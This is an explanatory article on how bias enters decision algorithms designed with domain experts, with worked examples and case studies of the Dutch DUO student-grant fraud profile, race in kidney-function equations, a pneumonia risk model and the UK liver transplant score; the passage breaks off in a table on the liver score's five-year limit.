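# Bias in algorithms designed with domain experts, and whether design can exclude it

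## How such algorithms are built and what counts as bias

A decision algorithm is a fixed procedure that takes information about a person and returns a score, a rank or a yes-or-no answer that somebody then acts on. Hospitals use such algorithms to estimate the risk of stroke, courts to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, and employers to shortlist applicants. Some are short enough to work out on paper, while others are statistical models fitted by computer to hundreds of thousands of past cases. The people who write the software rarely know enough about medicine or parole to design the algorithm alone, so they work with domain experts, who are specialists in the field where it will be used, such as transplant surgeons or fraud investigators.

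*FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on computing simple scores from data, traces the practice back at least to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners scores from 0 to 21, based on their criminal history and demographics, to estimate how likely they were to succeed on parole. Concern about bias came later. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in its errors about them, that is wrong by a stated moral, legal or statistical standard. Some designers respond to this concern by calling their system fair by design. To judge that claim, one has to know who made which decisions while the system was being built and what "fair by design" is meant to guarantee.

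### The steps of construction

Building an algorithm starts with a problem, usually stated by people in the domain, such as a hospital that wants to find patients who need extra care or a court that wants to know whom it can safely release. The construct is what the designers want to know or achieve. It tends to be vague at first, and developers play a large part in making it precise. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team in the United States. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its project manager asked for details of better "quality". The business staff decided that a good customer was one whom a given dealer would finance, but the data scientists replied that too few dealers shared their approval decisions.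 Business analysts then offered a rule of thumb from the trade that a credit score above 500 greatly improves a person's chances of approval, and the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. The models did little better than chance for people close to 500, and the company halted the project. No one group had defined the problem alone, and the experts' main contribution was a rule of thumb that happened to make the developers' work easier.

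By that point the team had also chosen a target variable, the measurable quantity that the algorithm predicts in place of the construct. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a lender might predict "creditworthiness" by predicting the probability of a missed loan payment. Developers make much of this choice, under pressure from whatever data they have, even though it depends on what creditworthiness or medical need consists in, which domain experts might be expected to decide. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they had picked their targets. The interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures the construct) against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and how easily the definition would carry over to another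 school district or clinic. They were stricter about some of these criteria than others. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance that it scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Several accepted imperfect validity if it kept the model simple or limited the resources it required. A target can therefore be easy to predict and still miss the construct. All the interviewees had some training or work experience in their field, so one person can be both a developer and, to some extent, a domain expert.

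The next step is to choose the features, the items of information about a person that the algorithm uses as input. Experts make more of the decisions at this step. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition in which people and AI agents worked together on data science problems. Several participants in the healthcare tasks built features by comparing patients' vital signs with medically defined normal ranges, which the data alone could not have supplied. Developers test which candidate features improve prediction, and someone has to decide which ones are not allowed. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that US courts use for people awaiting trial, has nine factors, according to *How the PSA Works*, a page from APPR, the reform initiative that supports the tool. The factors include age at arrest, past convictions and past failures to appear in court, but not race or sex.

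A model that learns from data also needs past cases with labels, or recorded answers. Developers and data engineers normally assemble the cases, and experts often supply the labels. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes creating "gold-standard" datasets as a common way to bring domain expertise into a project, especially in healthcare and law, where expert judgement defines what is correct. Other labels come from routine administration, such as the missed hearings and new arrests used for the PSA. According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, the data collected for the PSA covered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 US jurisdictions, but researchers could analyse only about half of them. In the rest, the data were incomplete or the court had detained the person, who therefore had no opportunity to miss a hearing.

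Once the features are chosen, people write the rule, a computer fits it to data, or the two methods are combined. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) gives the example of CHADS2, a score that experts wrote without training data and that doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. A patient gets 1 point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over, and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, for a maximum of 6. According to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), many widely used clinical scores also came from expert consensus and guidelines. Analysts can instead run a regression, which finds the feature weights that best reproduce the labels, and then round the weights into points. The makers of SAPS II, a hospital severity score,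 multiplied each weight by ten and rounded to the nearest whole number. For a fully learned model, developers choose the type of model and the quantity it should minimise, and the fitting procedure sets every weight. An expert who disagrees with the 2 points for stroke can argue with the person who chose them, but it is harder to dispute one weight among thousands in a learned model.

A score leads to a decision only once somebody sets a threshold. Setting it means judging how bad each kind of error is, so domain experts should have most of the say. In medical triage, as *AI Application Operations* (2026) points out, missing a sick patient may be far worse than a false alarm, and the team should weight its errors accordingly. Guerdan and colleagues mention clinicians helping to pick the cut-off above which a hospital recommends a patient for a care programme. For the PSA, local officials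 in each jurisdiction have to draw up a table matching scores to release conditions, so two counties can treat the same defendant differently even when the scores are identical. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* recommends that everyone on the team drawing up the table know the legal foundations of pretrial justice.

Developers usually test the algorithm on cases they did not use to fit it. For a rule with a threshold, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends checking the false positive and false negative rates. For a score that expresses a probability, it suggests checking the AUC and calibration (whether about 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be true cases). Domain experts check whether the failures make sense. In some industries, other specialists test specifically for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes the compliance programmes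 at US financial institutions as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work.

The last stage is deployment, when control passes to people who may have had no part in the earlier stages. Judges, for example, weigh the PSA's scores along with other information and keep their discretion. An organisation may also move a system to a setting its designers did not plan for, such as from a research hospital to a rural clinic with different patients and resources.

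### Three senses of bias

Arguments about whether an algorithm can be free of bias often go wrong because "bias" has at least three meanings, and people take a claim that is true of one and apply it to another.

In machine learning, bias can mean the prior assumptions that any learner needs to generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not. This is usually called inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without it cannot generalise at all. For example, suppose an agency records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight possible profiles, and knows the right answer for five of them. A rule is any assignment of yes or no to all eight profiles. Eight rules (2 × 2 × 2) agree with the five known answers, because each of the three unseen profiles can go either way. For any one unseen profile, four of these rules give yes and four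 give no. A learner therefore has no grounds for an answer unless it favours some of these rules over others, for instance simpler ones or ones that treat similar people similarly.

In statistics, bias means a systematic departure from the truth. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from random error, which cancels out on average. Accepting some statistical bias can be sensible, because an estimator that is slightly off on average may vary much less from one small sample to the next, and so come closer to the truth most of the time.

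Bias can also mean treatment that a moral or legal standard counts as wrong. US courts, for example, recognise disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats someone worse than comparable people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias in general as deviation from a standard, so the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their hypothetical example, designers who don't want to perpetuate an unjust distribution of healthcare deliberately train an allocation model on data showing the distribution they think there ought to be. The model is statistically biased relative to the actual population but unbiased relative to the moral standard.

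Mitchell's argument establishes that a learner needs some assumptions, but not which ones, so it does not show that wrongful treatment is unavoidable. In the example above, two learners with different assumptions can both match all five known answers but differ on the other three profiles, and it may be that only one of them denies a group something it is owed. A designer therefore cannot excuse a harmful assumption by pointing out that every learner makes some. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson 2022) illustrates that whether a rule does harm also depends on where it is used. Sorting people by surname is harmless at a conference registration desk. But in 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough, so pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

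Schwartz and colleagues state that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias in an AI system". This is a judgement about practice that covers human and institutional sources of bias as well as statistical ones. It does not follow from Mitchell's argument and needs separate evidence.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's division

The study of wrongful bias in software usually starts with *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, but there were earlier cases. According to Srinivasan and Chander's *Biases in AI Systems* (2021), the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination in 1988 because its program for shortlisting interview candidates was biased against women and applicants with non-European names. Scholars had also written earlier about the politics of technology and numerical indices of fairness, but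 according to OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, algorithmic bias became a full academic subject only by the late 1990s.

Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" to mean unfair discrimination by computer systems, rather than in its neutral statistical sense, and identified three sources. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who design the system, and usually exists before work on the system begins. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from trying to represent human matters in a form a computer can handle. Examples include a faulty random number generator that favours items at one end of a list and a clumsy formal definition of an ambiguous concept. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is complete, when the users differ from those the designers expected, such as when a system gives written instructions to people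 who cannot read.

Domain experts can be involved in pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. They bring assumptions, they help reduce a construct to a definition, and their picture of the typical patient or client shapes what the designers expect. Some cases are hard to classify, however. Stinson discusses Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes from the jolts of a passing car so that a city could direct its repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so reported more potholes. This bias could be called pre-existing (the inequality came first), technical (the app needed certain phones) or emergent (the designers misjudged who would use it). Stinson prefers to ask separately at which stage of the work the bias occurs and who, if anyone, is to blame for it. Well-meaning designers can produce a biased system, so evidence that the experts acted in good faith is relevant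 only to blame.

### Counting errors by group

Testers check whether a system errs differently about different groups by counting its errors in each group. For example, a hypothetical score might flag benefit claimants for fraud investigation in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 20 have. These shares, 50% and 20%, are called base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
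|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| True cases (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| True cases flagged | 40 | 16 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 4 |
| Innocent people flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Innocent people left alone | 40 | 64 |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 32 of 100 = 32% |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 32 = 50% |

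The true positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the algorithm flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the algorithm flags. Both rates are the same across the groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that the algorithm flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it is 80% in group A but 50% in group B.

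An innocent claimant has the same 20% risk of being flagged in either group, and could reasonably say that the score treats both groups alike. A flagged claimant from group B could reasonably object that their flag is less likely to indicate fraud than a flag in group A, yet investigators treat the two the same. Both read the table correctly, but they disagree about which denominator matters, everyone who is innocent or everyone who is flagged. The difference in precision comes entirely from the base rates. The comparison also depends on knowing who committed fraud, whereas real data contain only labels, which may be wrong.

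### What "fair by design" can claim

A firm that advertises a system as unbiased may have any of these measures in mind, or none. IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, advertised "zero gender or racial bias". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, and a final order now bars it from making claims about lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the complaint but declined to define bias. One definition is unequal error rates, while others might consider the developers' intentions or how diligently they tried to avoid disparities. Ferguson held that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation.

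For algorithms that score people, the phrase can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the algorithm uses no protected characteristic as an input. Anyone with the list of features can check this quickly, but it guarantees little about results, because a proxy (a variable that stands in for another) may carry the same information. Surnames were such a proxy in Toronto, and Srinivasan and Chander give the postal code as a proxy for race. The claim about inputs would be true of the PSA for race and sex but not for age.

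A designer may instead promise that a named measure stays within a stated bound on test data, for example that false positive rates in any two groups differ by at most two percentage points. A developer can sometimes prove this mathematically or enforce it when fitting the model. The promise need not hold for any other measure. The invented fraud score meets the two-point bound on false positive rates but would miss the same bound on precision by 28 points. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair, when the proof covers only one of several competing definitions and the judge would have to know to ask which. The result also applies only to the population from which the test data were drawn. *FairBED* (2026), which builds a fairness requirement into the way a model gathers its data, offers a related guarantee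 and states that it does not extend to situations outside the range the assessment covered.

The strongest promise is that the system will not wrongly disadvantage any group when people use it. A defendant or a patient would probably take "fair" to mean this. To support the promise, a designer needs a moral or legal standard for what counts as wrongful, reason to think that the target variable and the labels mean the same thing for every group, and evidence about what happens when judges, doctors or caseworkers act on the scores. The designer can get only part of this from test results and none of it from a list of inputs.

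## Experts' assumptions written in as rules and variables

Domain experts can shape an algorithm without supplying past cases for it to learn from. Their hypothesis about who is likely to fall ill or cheat can be written into the system as a risk factor, such as age in the UK's score for allocating donor livers, or as a weight that fixes how much a factor counts. It can also become a correction that adjusts the result for one group, or an exception that takes some people out of the procedure. Experts set the weights in CHADS2 themselves, but often they only choose the variable, and analysts estimate its weight from data. The Dutch student grant profile and the race term in US kidney tests both began as experts' hypotheses, and both stayed in use for more than a decade.

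### The Dutch student grant profile

Students in the Netherlands who live away from home can get a larger grant than those who live with their parents. DUO, the agency that pays it, wanted to catch students who had registered at another address but still lived at home. Between 2012 and 2023, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials visited almost 27,000 students to check where they lived, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud. DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to visit.

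DUO later commissioned Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to reconstruct how the profile came about. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) traces it to a pilot in the Twente region in 2009 and 2010. DUO's predecessor proposed risk criteria, local fraud investigators tried them out, and together they refined the list. Staff told the auditors that they had relied on experience, "common sense" and patterns they spotted by hand in lists of students, such as families whose children registered at each other's addresses. The main criteria were type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Nobody documented why these were suitable. The ministry and the enforcement agencies took part, but students did not.

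The profile gave each student a score between 0 and 180:

score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on education and is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 comes from a table that combines age and distance, with more points for students who are young or registered close to their parents. R3 adjusts for discrepancies in the recorded age and for how long the student has lived away. Suppose two students are the same age, live equally far from their parents, and have the same R2 and R3, which add up to 60. The one on a basic vocational course scores 72 and the one at university scores 48.

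DUO set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but no record shows how it chose those students, and some formulas are missing from the surviving spreadsheet. If investigators had already concentrated on vocational students, the weights would have reproduced their suspicion, because selective checking can appear to confirm the hypothesis that guided it.

DUO staff then went through the scored list and chose whom to visit. Their instructions were to look for students registered near their parents, a factor already included in the score. The instructions also included exceptions, such as one for student houses. DUO had checked 366 residents of such houses in Groningen in 2013, but it stopped checking student houses because it found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties.

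### Did the criteria predict misuse?

DUO considered the profile effective. In 2014, DUO established misuse in 38.9% of the students it checked, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. The 38.9% is the precision of the whole procedure, including the manual selection and home visits, so it cannot show whether any one criterion was sound. Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on two random samples, which could show this because neither the profile nor the staff had influenced who was in them. DUO had drawn these samples while the profile was in use, mainly to estimate how much misuse there was.

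| Students compared | Misuse in 2014 sample | Misuse in 2017 sample (vocational only) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational | 5 of 68 | 11 of 293 |
| University | 4 of 169 | – |
| Aged 15–18 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Aged 21–22 | 8 of 149 | 1 of 76 |
| 1 m to 1 km from parents | 5 of 21 | 0 of 24 |
| 50 km or more from parents | 0 of 137 | 1 of 45 |
| Two highest risk categories | 7 of 49 | 2 of 111 |
| All other categories | 7 of 338 | 9 of 182 |

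In 2014 there were no cases of misuse among the youngest students, whom the profile treated as the riskiest. Distance predicted misuse that year, though not among vocational students, and it did not predict misuse in 2017. Algorithm Audit concluded that there was too little statistical support for education and age, and some support for distance, mainly for students in higher education. The samples contain only 14 and 11 cases of misuse, too few to prove that the criteria were useless. But the profile alone probably doesn't explain the 38.9%, because only about 14% of the students in the two highest risk categories in 2014 were misusing the grant.

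### Whom DUO selected

The profile contained no information about ethnicity or migration. After a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, DUO checked its own profile for direct discrimination and found none. It seems not to have checked whether the criteria indirectly disadvantaged a group. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. That figure suggested a problem but could not measure it, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest.

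The national statistics office then supplied group-level data on students' origins. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of Dutch origin with students born outside Europe or with a parent born there. The second group made up 22% of the 248,650 students receiving the grant in early 2014. They were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for checks, and 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

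Education and distance acted as proxies for migration background. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of grant recipients in the two lowest levels of vocational education but 13.2% at university. They made up over 40% of those registered within a kilometre of their parents (though at a different postcode) and 11.1% of those 50 km or more away. They also tended to be older, and the profile gave older students fewer points, but this did not cancel the effect of education and distance.

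Manual selection added more bias than the formula did. Among students whom the profile had rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick one with a non-European background. In 2019 the profile no longer gave this group more high-risk ratings (the ratio was 0.9), partly because the parents' address was often unknown for students born abroad, which put them in a separate category. Staff still picked students from this group 3.6 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign of deliberate discrimination by individual officials and suggested that the instructions might be responsible, including the exception for student houses. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes an investigation which found that people knew as early as 2010 that DUO employees mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". Nobody re-examined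 the profile as a result.

The random samples are too small to show whether students with a migration background misuse the grant more often. If they do, that could explain part of the over-selection. But Dutch law lets an agency use a risk profile only if the distinctions it makes are suitable, necessary and proportionate, and DUO had no validated evidence that its profile met this test.

### Repaying the students

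The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That October, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit to one student, because the student had been selected for the visit in a discriminatory way. Eppo Bruins, then education minister, expected other courts to agree. He announced in the Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament of 11 November 2024, that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based selection between 2012 and June 2023. This would cover about 10,000 students and cost €61 million, including €14 million for administration. He accepted that students who had knowingly abused the grant would also get money back, since there was no other evidence to distinguish them from those who had not.

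The first payments, €200,000 for several dozen students, came in early 2025 (Advalvas, *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*, 2025). By April 2026 the government also planned to pay €2,000 in damages to students it had fined, according to *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a critical motion by a member of parliament.

DUO has checked students at random since June 2023. The ministry wants to return to some form of risk-based checking, but only after testing the new criteria for correlation with migration background. In *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), Amnesty International calls for strict regulation of risk profiling. A state commission on discrimination advised the government in June 2026 to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, as Advalvas reported in *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026).

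### Race in the estimation of kidney function

The race term in kidney equations was based on much better data than DUO's criteria, so it is a harder case. Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of around 100. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high creatinine level can mean the kidneys are failing or the person has a lot of muscle.

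In *A More Accurate Method To Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate from Serum Creatinine* (1999), Levey and colleagues found that Black participants had a higher measured GFR than white participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. They put race into their equation and explained the difference by pointing to earlier studies in which Black people had greater muscle mass on average. Levey and colleagues kept a race term in the equation they published in 2009, which many US laboratories adopted:

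eGFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here C is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411, and for women they are 0.7 and −0.329. The last factor raises the estimate for a Black patient by 15.9%.

For two men aged 50, one Black and one white, who both have a creatinine level of 3.6, C/κ is 4, so the term with min is 1 and the term with max is 4^−1.209, or about 0.187. The age term is about 0.704. Multiplying 141 by these two numbers gives an estimated GFR of 18.6 for the white man, and the race term raises this to 21.5 for the Black man. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney once their GFR is 20 or lower. The white man therefore qualifies, but the Black man would not qualify until his creatinine rose to just over 3.8.

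The study data did show an average difference, and the analysts estimated the multiplier from direct measurements of GFR. The evidence that muscle mass explained the difference was weaker. Muscle mass varies greatly among people of any race, and the equation had no rule for patients of mixed ancestry. If muscle was the reason for the correction, doctors could in principle have measured it. Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested the muscle explanation on more than 1,200 people with chronic kidney disease. The difference between Black and other participants remained after they accounted for body composition and many other influences on creatinine, so muscle mass, at least as they could measure it, was not the whole explanation.

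### What removing race changed

Inker and colleagues (2021) published a replacement in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They refitted the creatinine equation without a race variable, which also changed the other numbers in it. The new equation estimates 19.7 for both men in the example, so both would qualify. The researchers then compared the equations with measured GFR in about 4,000 other people. The table gives the median error in GFR units (millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface).

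| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term simply deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the 2021 equation is about as far off as the old one, but in the other direction. For everyone else, it is less accurate than the old one. The gap between the two groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5, so the 2021 equation is more biased if bias means a difference in average error, but less biased if it means giving different estimates to patients with identical test results. With every equation, at least 85% of the estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, so errors for individual patients are often much larger than the differences in the table.

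The direction of the error matters because doctors use the estimate for several purposes. A Black patient whose kidney function looks worse than it is may see a specialist or join a transplant list sooner. The same error may also lead doctors to prescribe too low a dose of a drug, withhold a drug, or turn someone down as a living kidney donor. Diao and colleagues (2021) raised such concerns in *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function*. Supporters of removing race from the equation replied that Black Americans already had higher rates of kidney failure and worse access to transplants, so an equation that delayed their care did the greater harm. The disagreement is partly about which mistakes are worse, which more accurate measurements of GFR would not settle.

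A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the 2021 equation and urged laboratories to use cystatin C more, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. When Inker and colleagues combined the two markers without using race, they got more accurate estimates and smaller differences between the groups. The extra test adds expense, but it reduces the need to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

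Patients who had already lost waiting time needed a separate remedy. The US transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023, it required them to search their lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to apply for a correction. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported that April. The correction moves these patients ahead of others because it does not increase the supply of kidneys. It cannot help people who died before it was introduced, or whose doctors never referred them because their estimated kidney function looked too good.

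### When the expert is right and the data mislead

Designers still have reason to include experts' hypotheses, because a model that relies on data alone can learn dangerous rules. In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, which doctors knew was wrong and dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

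The data accurately recorded what happened to asthmatic patients who received intensive care, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it sent them home. A model that followed the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would have recommended home treatment for patients whose survival had depended on intensive care. More data of the same kind would have strengthened the error, and testing on further cases from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because the rule predicted deaths correctly there too. Recognizing the error required someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

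The researchers noticed the asthma problem because the model that had learned it consisted of readable rules. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they feared that the network had learned other false patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later used data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients to build a model that shows doctors the contribution of each feature as a graph. It too associated asthma with lower risk, along with a history of chest pain. An expert can remove such a term from the model or redraw its graph. The model was also about as accurate as the less transparent ones they tried, so in this case making it readable sacrificed little accuracy.

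An expert's edit is also a hypothesis. A doctor who raises the risk for asthma relies on professional knowledge to overrule the data, much as the fraud investigators in Twente relied on theirs. The doctor and the investigators are both confident, so confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Checks on an expert's hypothesis

Designers first need a written reason for the hypothesis, specific enough to be proved wrong. The doctors' reason was that intensive care had kept asthmatic patients alive, which anyone can check against hospital records. An investigator has nothing comparable to look up when the reason is "common sense" about students.

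Designers then need evidence on the factor from cases that the hypothesis did not help select. DUO needed random samples large enough to test age, education and distance separately. Where experts suspect that past treatment has distorted the outcomes, as with asthma, a random sample of past patients would contain the same distortion, so designers also have to examine how people were treated. A good result does not last indefinitely. In 2015 the Netherlands abolished the grant for new students in higher education, which left mostly vocational students to check. DUO considered adjusting the profile but kept it, and in the 2017 sample the profile did not help find misuse.

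A factor that passes this test may still be a stand-in for something else. Including race made the 2009 kidney equation more accurate, but doctors could learn nothing from it about an individual patient's muscles. Designers should ask what the factor is supposed to represent and whether they can measure that more directly, as cystatin C allows to some extent. If they can't, they have to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies treating people differently because of their group, and doctors or investigators have no special authority on that question.

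Finally, someone has to count the errors affecting each group at every step where the hypothesis has an effect. At DUO, those steps included the staff instructions and the exceptions, where most of the over-selection arose. If an agency doesn't hold the ethnicity or migration data this requires, it can ask a statistics office for group totals, as DUO eventually did. It can also look for groups with unusual results without specifying the groups in advance, a method that *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies to the DUO profile.

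Publishing the hypothesis makes these checks possible but does not ensure that anyone carries them out. DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings, yet Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that using them risked bias. A designer who relies on openness as a safeguard therefore has to assign someone to test the criteria, with the data to do so and the authority to have the criteria changed.

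## Problem descriptions that leave something out

An algorithm can be accurate and still disadvantage a group if it answers a narrower question than the one its designers meant to ask. The target variable usually captures only part of the construct. Ordinary testing won't reveal the missing part, because developers test a model against the target. In simplified form:

construct = target + omitted part

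Suppose a model predicts the target perfectly and gives two people the same score. Any difference between them in what the designers care about must come from the part the target omits. If that part is equally large on average in two groups, the model will misjudge individuals, but neither group will lose out overall. If it is larger on average in one group, members of that group will on average have a stronger claim than other people with the same score, and the ranking will place them too low. Predicting the target more accurately does not correct this. In the UK's system for allocating donor livers, the target omitted most of a young patient's future life.

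### How the UK liver score works

Until 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs organ donation in the UK, offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need. In November 2013 a working group began looking for a better system. According to the agency's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

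The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, ranking by utility favours those likely to live longest after a transplant, and ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most extra life from one. Each goal would pick a different person. The working group chose benefit, which the agency defines as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. This definition has no time limit. The agency's page *National Liver Offering Scheme* also describes the expected results as more "life-years gained from transplanted livers" and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

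The developers, a team of doctors and statisticians, built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how the team decided which predictions to rank patients by. Using records that had not been used to build the models, the team simulated who would have received each liver if patients were ranked by the first model's predictions, the second's, or the difference between them. The team then compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life under each ranking. The difference, named the Transplant Benefit Score, gave the best results and came into use in March 2018.

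The score ranks most adults with long-term liver disease or liver cancer for livers from donors who suffered brain death. Patients in immediate danger come before them. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. When a liver becomes available for ranking, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and the patients to make two predictions for each patient. It subtracts one from the other, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. Both predictions stop at five years:

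score = E[min(T₁, 5 years)] − E[min(T₀, 5 years)]

T₁ is how long the patient would live with this liver, and T₀ is how long they would live without a transplant. E is the average over the possible outcomes, and min is the smaller of the two values in the brackets. A patient who would live another 30 years with a new liver therefore counts as living five. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the developers' reason for this limit, that five years of follow-up data were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

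### What the five-year limit does

Researchers later applied the score to 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. They combined these patients' records with representative synthetic data. The table gives the median predictions in days (five years is 1,826 days).

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
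| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 | 598 |
| Gain | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |

The gains in the last row are the differences between the medians. The median scores of actual patients were almost the same, at 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger one.

Age makes little difference to predicted survival with a transplant, because the predictions for both patients are close to the five-year limit. About 85% of patients survive five years after the operation. If the other 15% lived one year on average, the overall average would be 4.4 years, or roughly 1,600 days. Within five years, a 30-year-old has almost no chance to outlive a 65-year-old who also does well. Nearly all of the 624-day difference in gain therefore comes from the predictions without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures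 need, although its supporters had said the main reason to replace the old system was to model survival after a transplant.

To see the effect of the limit, suppose a 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one.

| Years of life gained (invented patients) | Aged 65 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the first 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
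| Counting the first 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Counting the first 20 years | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 | 35 − 3 = 32 |

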